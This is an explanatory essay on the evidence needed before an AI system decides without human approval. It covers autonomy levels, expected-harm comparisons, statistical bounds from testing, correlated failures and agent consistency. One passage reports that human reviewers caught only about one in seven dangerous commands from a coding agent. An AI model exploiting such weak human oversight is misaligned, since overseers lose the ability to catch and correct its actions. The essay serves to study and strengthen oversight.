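# How much evidence is enough before an AI system is allowed to make decisions

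## What giving a system decision authority means

An AI system has decision authority when its output takes effect without a person approving it first. Software that grants or refuses loans has this authority, but software that only scores applications for a bank officer does not. Hospitals, regulators, companies and courts now have to decide when to give a system decision authority and what evidence to require first. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long faced a similar question about automatic controls, and some of the vocabulary comes from them. The rest comes from medicine, statistics and psychology. A good test score is not enough evidence on its own, because a system that makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces can still do more damage.

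### Four degrees of authority

Suppose a customer asks a shop for a refund. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, written for product and engineering teams, lists refund approval among the jobs that suit an AI agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks on someone's behalf), because refunds involve judgement and exceptions that fixed rules handle badly. A shop can involve an AI system in this decision in four ways.

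Under *advice*, the system reads the order history and the complaint and recommends a refund or a refusal, and a clerk decides. Under *approval first*, the system decides and prepares the payment, but sends no money until a clerk approves it. Under *review afterwards*, the system pays or refuses at once, and a clerk later checks all the decisions or a sample of them and can reverse bad ones. Under *sole decision*, nobody reviews an individual case unless the customer disputes the decision.

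Under the strict definition, decision authority begins at the level where people review the system's decisions afterwards. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, has nearly the same four levels. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of research on agents, uses a different scale, which runs from recommendation, through reversible action under approval, to direct action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five levels after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

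Feng and his co-authors argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from what the agent is capable of. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, and can let a much weaker one run unattended on a simple, well-bounded job. So evidence that a system is capable doesn't by itself justify letting it decide, because someone still has to choose the level and justify that choice.

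A system can also gain decision authority without anyone choosing to grant it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that Anthropic studied millions of interactions with its models and its coding agent, and found that experienced users moved from approving each step towards automatic approval, though they also interrupted more often when something looked unusual. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause catastrophe, separates formal authority from practical influence because a system may have technical access that goes beyond its permissions, or may sway the person who holds the right to decide. A clerk who approves every refund the system proposes has in effect handed over the decision while remaining responsible for it. Approval protects the customer and the shop only if the clerk has the information,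 competence and time to judge the case, and can in practice refuse.

OpenAI advises developers to keep people involved in sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as large refunds, "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". That phrase doesn't specify how much confidence is enough or what should produce it.

### Operating conditions

A sensible shop gives an AI system authority over refunds only under stated operating conditions, meaning the cases, users, places and tools that the permission covers. For example, the system might be allowed to issue refunds under $100 on domestic orders when they are requested in English through the website, with access only to the payment tool.

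The idea comes from the "operational design domain" in automated driving. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), from the British standards body's glossary, defines this as the conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function", such as limits on geography, time of day and type of road. In *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from a safety programme at the University of York, Hawkins writes that a developer must show that the vehicle drives safely inside these conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by returning control to a driver or by minimising the risk on its own. If the developer cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough, the remedy is to restrict the conditions further.

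The same applies to refunds. A system may handle small domestic orders very well but be unable to recognise a disputed business order submitted through the wrong form. That system is not ready to decide alone, even on small orders, because it will sometimes decide a case outside its authority. It needs to pass such cases to a clerk, which is called escalation.

The conditions also determine which evidence counts. Ten thousand correct small refunds are good evidence about the next small refund, but much weaker evidence about a large one, where a fraudster has more reason to try. Zhu and Cai argue that any result applies to a whole configuration: the AI model, the software around it (instructions, memory, tools, permissions), the environment in which it acts, and the person or institution that delegates the task. They point to an earlier study of coding agents in which the design of the commands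 and feedback available to the model materially changed its behaviour. If the shop swaps the model or adds a tool, last year's results come from a system it no longer runs. They still have some value, but someone has to argue that they apply to the new system.

*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, is stricter. A system that has never performed a type of task starts as "unproven" on it, whatever its general capabilities, and moves up only on evidence from work at lower levels of autonomy. A matrix limits how much autonomy a good record allows. On well-defined, easily checked work where the system has a mature record, the default is the fourth tier of autonomy if errors are minor and internal, but only the second if they have legal, financial or safety consequences. The grades ("emerging", "established", "mature") have no numbers attached, so the matrix sets the order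 of the steps but not how much evidence each one requires.

### Accuracy, reliability, trust and trustworthiness

People use these four words loosely, and arguments about authority go wrong when one stands in for another.

Accuracy is the share of cases a system gets right. Reliability is how dependably it performs across repeated runs, different kinds of case and changed conditions, including how bad its failures are. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) surveys practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries and divides reliability into four parts: consistency (behaving the same way when a task is repeated), robustness (performing well when conditions change), predictability (whether the system can recognise when it is likely to fail) and safety (here meaning only that failures stay within bounds).

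They object that systems can have the same accuracy even when any manager would want to tell them apart. Suppose two refund systems are each right 97% of the time. One makes all its mistakes on orders paid with gift cards, and the other makes them at random. The shop can send gift-card orders to a clerk and let the first system handle everything else almost perfectly. It can't do this with the second system, because the mistakes follow no pattern. A harmless formatting slip also lowers accuracy by as much as a deleted customer database.

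Trusting a system is different from giving it decision authority. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) repeats a standard definition from automation research, in which trust is a person's attitude that an agent will help them achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, so people may distrust a trustworthy system or trust an untrustworthy one.

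Under the test in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a person's trust in a system is warranted if it would change when the system's trustworthiness changed. A manager who trusts the refund system because its messages are fluent and polite would still trust it if its error rate doubled, so that trust is unwarranted even if the system happens to be excellent.

Lee and See explain in *Trust in automation* that trust guides what people do when a machine is too complex to understand completely, and that people often fail to rely on automation appropriately. A survey of staff confidence in a system is therefore evidence about the staff. It may predict whether they will check the system's work, but it cannot replace a test of the system.

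Trustworthiness also covers more than reliability. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that NIST, the US standards agency, is now revising, lists security, privacy, transparency, explainability, accountability and the management of harmful bias alongside validity, reliability and safety. A refund system could decide every case correctly and still leak card numbers. But NIST treats "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition and the base for the other characteristics, so it is reasonable to begin with errors and their consequences.

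### Comparing expected harm

Counting errors requires a reference standard, an independent answer or outcome against which both the system and people are scored. For refunds, it might be the joint verdict of two senior employees who read the whole file, including delivery records, without seeing what the clerk or the system decided. The clerks' own past decisions would make a poor standard, because the clerks would automatically score 100% and the system would be marked wrong each time it corrected one of their mistakes.

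The human baseline is the measured performance of specified people on the same or comparable decisions. The relevant people are the clerks who do the job now, working at their usual pace and with their usual queue, rather than an ideal expert with ample time.

A system that decides refund requests can make two kinds of error. If approving a refund is the "positive" answer, a false positive is a refund the shop paid but did not owe, and a false negative is a refusal of money the customer was due. The shop loses money in the first case and the customer does in the second, but accuracy counts both errors the same.

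The basic rule for granting authority follows from this. Compare the expected harm of the new process with the expected harm of the process it replaces. Expected harm is how often each kind of error happens, multiplied by how much it costs, and summed:

$$H = N\sum_k p_k c_k$$

Here *N* is the number of cases, $p_k$ is the probability that a case ends in an error of kind *k*, and $c_k$ is the cost of one such error. Rabanser and colleagues also base their safety score on the probability of a violation times its expected severity, a formulation they take from risk analysis of the early 1980s.

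Suppose the shop runs 1,000 past refund requests through both processes. The clerks make 50 minor errors, and the shop counts each as one unit of loss. The system makes 30 errors, 27 of them minor. In the other 3, it pays a very large sum to a fraudster, and the shop counts each of these as 20 units.

| Process | Errors | Accuracy | Expected harm per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 50 | 95% | 50 × 1 = 50 units |
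| System | 30 | 97% | (27 × 1) + (3 × 20) = 87 units |

The system errs less often and does more harm. On accuracy alone the shop would have promoted it.

This verdict is fragile. If only one of the 30 errors had been serious, the system's total would have been 49 units and it would have narrowly won. Another thousand cases might easily contain one serious error, or six, so the comparison needs a confidence bound (the highest or lowest true rate still compatible with the data) before anyone relies on it. The figure of 20 units is also somebody's judgment that one large fraud is as bad as twenty small mistakes. If the right number were 7, the system would come out ahead.

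The rule compares whole processes, including the people in them. Having a clerk approve each refund first reduces harm only if the clerk catches errors. To bring the harm in the table from 87 units down to 50, the clerk would have to prevent 37 units, or about 43%. Real reviewers may fall well short of that. In a company study behind Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers approving a coding agent's commands caught roughly one dangerous command in seven. If a clerk stopped one refund error in seven, regardless of severity, about 75 units of harm would remain, before counting wages, delays and good decisions overturned by mistake.

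Green concluded in a 2022 critique of government policies on human oversight that "people are unable to perform the desired oversight functions". Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) quote this conclusion in *AI and Human Oversight* but still favour human oversight in proportion to risk. The arithmetic requires only that an organisation measure what its reviewers catch before it takes credit for having them, which is a less bleak conclusion than Green's.

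Narrowing the system's authority may work better than adding review. Suppose the three frauds were all among the 100 largest refunds and the 27 minor errors were among the other 900. If the clerks keep the 100 large cases and make their usual 5% of errors, at one unit each, total harm falls to 27 + 5 = 32 units, less than under either process alone. The shop would have to confirm this on new cases, because it chose the cutoff after seeing where the errors were.

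The rule also has gaps. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) points out that a team of a person and an AI system can outperform either one alone and still be bad in absolute terms, and that a better average can hide worse errors for some group of people. The same holds for any comparison with a baseline, so a system that makes fewer errors than careless clerks may still make too many. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a hard constraint, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophe in the remaining 1% can look fine when safety is averaged with everything else. Aviation regulators work this way too, with a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Expected harm is usually a good enough measure for a refund desk, but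 where a single failure can kill, an institution has good reason to cap the probability of the worst outcome as well.

Each part of the comparison needs a different kind of evidence. Statistical theory gives the number of cases needed to support a claimed error rate, and repeated tests show whether the same case gets the same outcome twice. Comparisons with people show whether the system performs better than they do, and controlled trials show whether letting the system decide improves results. Supervised pilots test whether it can handle live cases while someone can still step in, and the records of deployed systems show how often rare, serious failures happen at scale. Studies of trust and delegation examine whether the people working with a system rely on it when they should. Institutions then have to weigh all this evidence together, and the American Medical Association's framework is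 one model for doing so.

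## How much testing a claim of reliability needs

If the shop runs its refund system on 1,000 past requests and finds no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be well above zero. A system that makes a serious error in one of every 2,000 cases would get through 1,000 cases without one about 60% of the time. The shop can, however, calculate an upper confidence bound on the true rate.

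### What a clean run shows

Let *p* be the probability that the system fails in any one case, and suppose the *n* test cases are independent, so that one result tells you nothing about the next. The chance of no failure in a single case is 1 − *p*, and the chance of no failure in all of them is $(1-p)^n$. This chance shrinks as *p* grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which it has shrunk to 5%:

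$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the test turns up one failure, the bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of *at most* one failure is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{4.74}{n}$$

| Cases tested | 95% upper bound, no failures | 95% upper bound, one failure |
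|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% |

A run of 250 cases without a failure, the length of one review stage in a Utah pilot described later, is compatible with a true failure rate as high as one in 84. One failure raises each upper bound on the failure rate by more than half. Returning to the bound for 250 cases without a failure would then take 397 cases in total, with no further failures.

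The 95% means that if the true failure rate is above the bound, a test with no failures happens at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular system's failure rate is below the bound. Stating that probability requires some view, formed before the test, of how reliable the system is.

The test also often fails good systems. A system that makes a serious error in 0.1% of cases is well below the 0.3% bound, but it would complete 1,000 cases without a serious error only 37% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, it would need a true error rate of about 0.01%, one-thirtieth of the bound.

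The same reasoning shows that the earlier comparison of clerks and system settled little. The system made 3 serious errors in 1,000 requests, and the 95% lower and upper bounds on that rate are about 0.8 and 7.7 per thousand. At 20 units of loss for each serious error, and with 27 minor errors as before, the system's expected harm could be from about 43 to about 180 units, a range that includes the clerks' 50.

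### 275 million miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, applied the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars. In 2013, American road traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without killing anyone. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

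Those cars would also have to be much safer than human drivers to have a fair chance of passing. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a fleet ten times safer would have about a 74% chance.

Showing that the cars are *better* by some modest amount takes far more driving, because now the fleet has to accumulate enough deaths for a difference in rates to stand out. If $\lambda_0$ is the human rate and $\lambda_1$ the fleet's, the miles needed are

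$$n = \lambda_1\left(\frac{z_\alpha + z_\beta}{\lambda_0 - \lambda_1}\right)^2$$

where $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence and $z_\beta$ depends on the test's power, meaning the chance that it detects an improvement that is really there. The difference between the rates enters as a square, so halving the improvement roughly quadruples the driving. For a fleet that is 20% safer than people, Kalra and Paddock get 5 billion miles. But that figure gives a power of only 50%, so a fleet that really was 20% safer would fail the test half the time. At 80% power they get 11 billion, and if the improvement is 5% instead of 20%, 215 billion, which would take their hundred cars nearly 10,000 years.

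| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than people, with no failure seen | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| 20% better than people, with 80% power | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The arithmetic is right, but most of its assumptions favour the cars. It assumes that every mile carries the same risk, whether on an empty motorway or at a city junction, and that the human rate is known and fixed. In fact, that rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Kalra and Paddock point out that allowing for uncertainty in the human rate would increase the mileage needed.

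The choice of baseline also matters. The report's baseline includes motorcycles, whose riders die at about 20 times the overall rate. In a 2025 mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman warns against comparing cars driven in low-risk conditions with a human average that includes high-risk ones. The website Driverless Future objected that the report should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. The site's figures show about 9% more deaths than fatal crashes, so counting crashes would raise the 275 million miles to roughly 300 million.

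*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and two car companies for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This doesn't affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the binomial formula above. It hardly affects the 5-billion-mile figure either, because a fleet that is 20% safer would cause about 43 deaths over that distance, and Kalra and Paddock consider the normal approximation acceptable above 30.

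By the table's figures, a hundred cars driving for a month without a crash could be enough to show that they match the human crash rate. But fewer crashes do not guarantee fewer deaths, just as fewer refund errors did not guarantee less harm.

### Why testing alone cannot reach one in a billion

Aviation's target for a critical system is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, estimated that even this rate leaves about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

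They asked what a failure-free test lets you predict. Take an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, and a system that has run for a time $t_0$ without failing. The probability that it runs for a further time *t* is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

so the chance that it survives another stretch as long as the test is one half. To be 95% sure, the observer can look ahead only about a nineteenth of the length of the test. After 1,000 clean refunds, that is about 50 more refunds. To expect an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would have to watch a billion failure-free hours, or more than 100,000 years.

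Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper from the same year, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would take 114 years on average to produce one failure, which is too few to estimate a rate.

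Engineers who instead fix faults as they find them and extrapolate from the improvement still face very long tests, because reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command-and-control system whose average time to failure was 289 units after 6,380 units of testing and 1,054 after 74,364. Nearly twelve times the testing had raised the average time to failure less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up early and get fixed. The remaining faults are rarer, so each takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for a program from which testers had removed six bugs. The program would reach the aviation target after 23 bugs had been removed, and testers would wait about 340,000 years for the last of them to appear.

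These arguments concern failure rates below roughly one in ten million per hour. They don't rule out showing that a refund system makes a serious error in fewer than one case in a thousand, which takes 3,000 cases without a serious error.

Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. A flight computer handles ten inputs a second, so testing it takes as long as flying it. A system that receives one input a day but can process a test input in a tenth of a second could reach the same target in about 1.3 years of testing. Much decision-making software is like this, and a shop could replay a year of refund requests in far less than a year. Butler and Finelli mention that someone must also determine whether each answer was right. If the reference standard is two senior employees reading the whole file, at ten minutes a file, 30,000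 cases would take each of them 5,000 hours.

### What prior confidence buys

Littlewood and Strigini preferred Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior (a probability assigned to each possible failure rate before the test) and updates it on the results. They saw that this doesn't solve the problem, because an observer who needs a median time to failure of a million hours, and can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test starts.

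Hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, and when the test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the shape of the prior the analyst picked. Conservative Bayesian inference requires less. The version in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) needs little more from the assessor than a confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is at or below some ambitious engineering goal $\varepsilon$. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim that the rate is below $p$.

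After *n* clean cases, the least favourable prior puts all of $\theta$ exactly on the goal and the remaining doubt just above *p*, where it is hardest to rule out. The confidence the assessor can then claim is

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Zhao and colleagues applied this to Kalra and Paddock's problem, setting *p* to the human death rate and the goal to cars 100 times safer. They calculated the mileage for prior confidence of 10% and 90%. The other two rows come from the same formula.

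| Confidence before road testing that the cars are 100 times safer than people | Death-free miles needed for 95% confidence that they are at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

A developer who starts with 50% confidence needs almost the same mileage as in the RAND calculation, while one who starts with 95% needs no road test because the conclusion was already in the prior. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) presents the method as a way to make testing feasible for developers who are already fairly confident. The method does reduce testing for them, but the reliability claim then depends on the evidence behind their initial confidence.

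Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation, past experience with similar systems, and verifying simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, such as one that stops the car. I find the last the most persuasive. The shop's equivalent is ordinary payment code that refuses any refund above $100, which can be checked line by line, whatever the AI model does. A good track record is weaker support than it looks. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who starts with no opinion about a development method and sees it succeed *n* times out of *n* should put the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight comparable systems that have each been shown to meet the target.

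A single failure can cancel the benefit of a strong prior. After one death, a standard Bayesian analysis with a flat prior needs 1.15 billion miles to support a death rate of about 0.4 per 100 million miles. The conservative method needs 3.9 billion, even with 90% prior confidence that the cars meet the goal. This is because its least favourable prior after a death assigns that 90% to death rates so close to zero that a death would be almost impossible, so the death sharply reduces that confidence.

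Zhao and colleagues show that the worst-case prior for one question, such as the average failure rate, can give over-optimistic answers to another, such as the probability that the failure rate is below a limit. Whether a prior is cautious therefore has to be calculated for each question rather than judged by instinct.

### What breaks the calculation

All of this assumes independent cases, but real cases come in clusters. Suppose the shop's 1,000 test requests came from 100 customers with ten requests each. If the system always treats a customer's requests alike, the shop has effectively tested only 100 cases, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.3%. When cases within a cluster are only partly alike, survey statisticians divide the number of cases by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where *m* is the size of each cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation within it. With ten requests per customer and a correlation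 of 0.5, the 1,000 requests count as about 182 independent cases, and the bound is about 1.6%.

Clustering can also make random variation look like a trend. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reanalysed Californian records of disengagements, the moments when a test car leaves autonomous mode. The variance of Waymo's monthly counts was about twice what independent events would produce, and Pony AI's was three times. Waymo's disengagement rate had seemed to be falling, but when Pan and colleagues increased the standard error from 0.011 to 0.016 to match the actual variation, they could no longer distinguish the trend from zero. Doubling the variance roughly doubles the amount of data needed for the same precision.

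*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to tests whose results may be correlated. In its self-driving example, seeing some failures can eventually let confidence in a bound approach certainty. Failures presumably help reveal how correlated the results are, while a run without failures may just be a long lucky streak.

Shared causes of failure matter most when an institution relies on one system to check another. If the refund system misses 1% of frauds and a second system also misses 1%, the pair will miss one in 10,000 if their failures are independent. If both miss the same frauds, the pair still misses 1%. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed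 together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder to handle, so separate programmers make mistakes on the same ones. Pan and colleagues report that AI agents built on the same model also tend to fail together.

Testing may not reveal a connection between two programs' failures. If the programs fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will most likely show no joint failure.

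Test cases can also differ from the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini insist that the test must be a statistically representative sample of actual use, because the same software can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. Suppose 5% of live refund requests are of a kind missing from the 1,000 test cases. The clean run gives no evidence about those requests, and in the worst case the system gets all of them wrong. The bound on its overall error rate becomes 0.95 × 0.3% + 5%, or about 5.3%. More testing on the familiar 95% would barely lower that bound. The shop has to test the missing kind or exclude it from the system's operating conditions.

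Poor records also weaken the evidence. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that either lets a self-driving car proceed or intervenes. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed hazards. If the log records only "four failures", the assessor can't tell how many hazards the monitor missed. Salako and Muhammad find that even deliberately cautious use of such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. For a refund system, the log should at least separate wrongful payments from wrongful refusals.

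Extending or repeating a failed test makes a system more likely to pass when it shouldn't. To show an error rate below 1%, the shop needs 299 error-free cases. Suppose it finds one error and extends the test to 473 cases, the number at which a single error would still support a 1% bound. A system whose true error rate is 1% now has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%, and each further extension raises that chance. If the shop instead starts again with 299 new cases after every failed test, and allows five attempts, the chance is about 22%. The shop can avoid this by fixing the number of attempts beforehand and dividing the 5% chance among them. With five attempts at 1% each, it would need 459 error-free cases to pass any one attempt.

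Model updates are the most awkward problem for AI, since test results apply only to the configuration that was tested. Pan and colleagues propose retesting the affected parts after any change of model, prompt, tool or workflow. Discarding all earlier evidence after each change would make frequent updates impossible, while keeping all of it would mean assuming that updates never make the system worse. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can do any amount of harm.

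Zhao and colleagues quantify the middle ground with a car whose old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim above with a 90% prior. They ask how many death-free miles the new version needs to support the same claim.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one | Further death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
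| 80% | about 170 million |

If there is a 1% doubt that a new version is at least as good as the old one, it needs 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, it needs more than twice the mileage that the old version did, because the old version started with 90% confidence in its engineering goal, while the new one has only an 80% chance of being at least as good as its predecessor. The same calculation applies to moving an unchanged car to a new city. An institution using AI therefore has good reason to tie any grant of authority to a specific model version, and to ask the supplier exactly what changed before accepting a new one.

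### Better, no worse, or merely not shown to differ

An institution replacing people with an AI system usually wants to compare the new process with the old one, not just show that the failure rate is below some limit. There are two sound ways to do this. Showing *superiority* requires data that rule out that the new process is as bad as the old one or worse. Showing *non-inferiority* requires data that rule out that it is worse by more than a margin fixed in advance.

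Finding no significant difference between an AI system and the clerks it would replace is weak evidence that the system is at least as reliable, because a small enough study will nearly always find none. Suppose the clerks make 5 errors in 100 cases and the system makes 8 in another 100. The difference is not statistically significant, and a vendor might report that the system performs "comparably". But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 percentage points in the system's favour to about 10 points against it, so the system could be making three times as many errors as the clerks.

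For a non-inferiority test, suppose the clerks' true error rate is 5%, the system's is also 5%, and the shop will tolerate at most 2 percentage points more. It wants 95% confidence and 80% power. The number of cases that the clerks and the system must each handle is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times (0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.95)}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}470$$

The first bracket contains the same two constants as Kalra and Paddock's formula, the second measures how much error counts vary by chance, and the denominator is the squared distance between the true difference and the margin. The answer depends heavily on both the true error rate and the aim.

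| What the shop wants to show | System's true error rate | Cases for each side |
|---|---|---|
| Not worse by 2 points or more | 5%, same as the clerks | about 1,470 |
| Not worse by 2 points or more | 3% | about 300 |
| Better than the clerks | 3% | about 1,190 |
| Better than the clerks | 5%, same as the clerks | no number is enough |

Non-inferiority takes the least testing to show when the system is actually better. Kalra and Paddock note that a non-inferiority test might need fewer miles if society would accept self-driving cars that are slightly worse than human drivers but expects them to be better. With a margin of 20% and cars that are really 20% safer, their formula gives 2.8 billion miles instead of 11 billion, which is still far too many to drive before release.

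The margin makes the smaller test possible, so it needs to be justified. A margin of two percentage points on a base error rate of 5% allows 40% more errors, or 20,000 extra in a million decisions. Halving the margin to one point would raise the number of test cases needed from 1,470 to almost 5,900. A shop that chooses its margin after seeing the results can make almost any system pass. Because errors differ so much in severity, the shop would do better to set the margin in terms of expected harm than number of errors.

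## Testing whether a system performs consistently

An upper bound on a system's failure rate doesn't show whether the same cases fail every time. Suppose agent A always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the other 20%, while agent B solves every task 80% of the time. Both score 80% on average. But if each agent attempts a randomly chosen task five times, A has an 80% chance of succeeding all five times, because its result on a given task never changes. B's chance is $0.8^5$, or about 33%.

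The gap appears only when a task is repeated. Both agents have the same 33% chance of completing five different tasks without an error. A shop whose customers each ask once would therefore count about as many errors from A as from B, but it would have different options for dealing with them.

The shop can leave A's failures to a clerk if those cases share a feature it can see in advance, as with the earlier refund system that failed only on gift-card orders. Without such a feature, the shop knows which old requests A got wrong but can't tell which new ones it will get wrong. B's failures share no such feature. Two customers with identical claims may get different answers from B, and a fraudster can exploit that by asking again. If B pays a false claim one time in five, a fraudster who tries five times has a 67% chance of being paid at least once.

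B has one advantage, which is that the shop could run it five times on each request and take the majority answer. That answer would be right about 94% of the time, provided no payment is made until the majority is known. Repeating A wouldn't help, because it would give the same wrong answer each time.

### Measuring repeated success

Researchers use two measures of success over repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks a flight successfully 70% of the time. In three attempts, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once and a 34% chance of succeeding every time. Pass@k makes sense for a programmer who picks the best of several drafts, but pass^k is more relevant when a system has decision authority,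 because no one chooses among its attempts.

The 34% is 0.7 cubed, which is correct only for an agent like B. An agent like A with the same average would succeed three times out of three on 70% of tasks. The average alone doesn't determine pass^k, so a tester has to run each task several times and count the successes for each task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which used ten runs of each of 500 tasks, notes that much related work instead reports only first-attempt success, too often from a single run.

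*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves every time, sometimes or never. It also uses a paired statistical test to compare the number of successes on each task before and after a change to the agent. This comparison counts a rise from one success in three attempts to two as an improvement, even though the agent still isn't dependable on that task. A shop could use the same method to check whether a supplier's update made the refund system worse on requests it used to handle.

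Real agents fall somewhere between A and B. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and succeeded only some of the time on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on that last group, its average success rate is 50%, and its chance of succeeding five times in a row on a randomly chosen task is about 34%. An agent like B with the same average would have a 3% chance.

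Running each request five times still misses many occasional failures. If a system mishandles a particular request one time in 20, all five runs will come out right 77% of the time. Runs of the same request also tend to have similar results, so five runs of each of 200 requests provide less evidence than 1,000 independent cases.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues divided reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and tried to measure each. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings, processes cancellations and issues refunds. They used only 26 of its 50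 airline tasks, because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24.

They ran every task five times and, where a model allowed it, turned off the deliberate randomness in how it picks words. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in parallel computation. With the randomness left on, agents might be less consistent than these results suggest.

Their measure of outcome consistency is

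$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2$$

where *T* is the number of tasks and $p_t$ is the share of runs on task *t* that succeed. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, which is $p(1-p)$ and can never exceed 0.25. Dividing the variance by that maximum gives $4p(1-p)$, and subtracting this from 1 gives $(2p-1)^2$.

| Agent | Success rate on each task | Accuracy | Outcome consistency |
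|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% on four-fifths of tasks, 0% on the rest | 80% | 1 |
| B | 80% on every task | 80% | 0.36 |
| Coin flip | 50% on every task | 50% | 0 |
| Always fails | 0% on every task | 0% | 1 |

The last row shows that a consistency score means little without the accuracy beside it, because a system that always fails is perfectly consistent. With only five runs per task, chance agreement also raises the scores, so B would average about 0.49 and the coin flip 0.2.

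An earlier version of the paper got this calculation wrong by overestimating the variance by a factor of *K*/(*K* − 1) for *K* runs. Every task without a unanimous outcome received a negative score, which the formula raised to zero. An agent that succeeded four times out of five therefore scored no better for consistency than one that succeeded about half the time. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's dashboard, credits four readers with spotting the mistake.

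The other consistency measures compare the actions an agent takes, their order, and how much computing and money it uses. Agents mostly chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. For refunds, the order matters less than the outcome, although an auditor would find a changing procedure harder to check.

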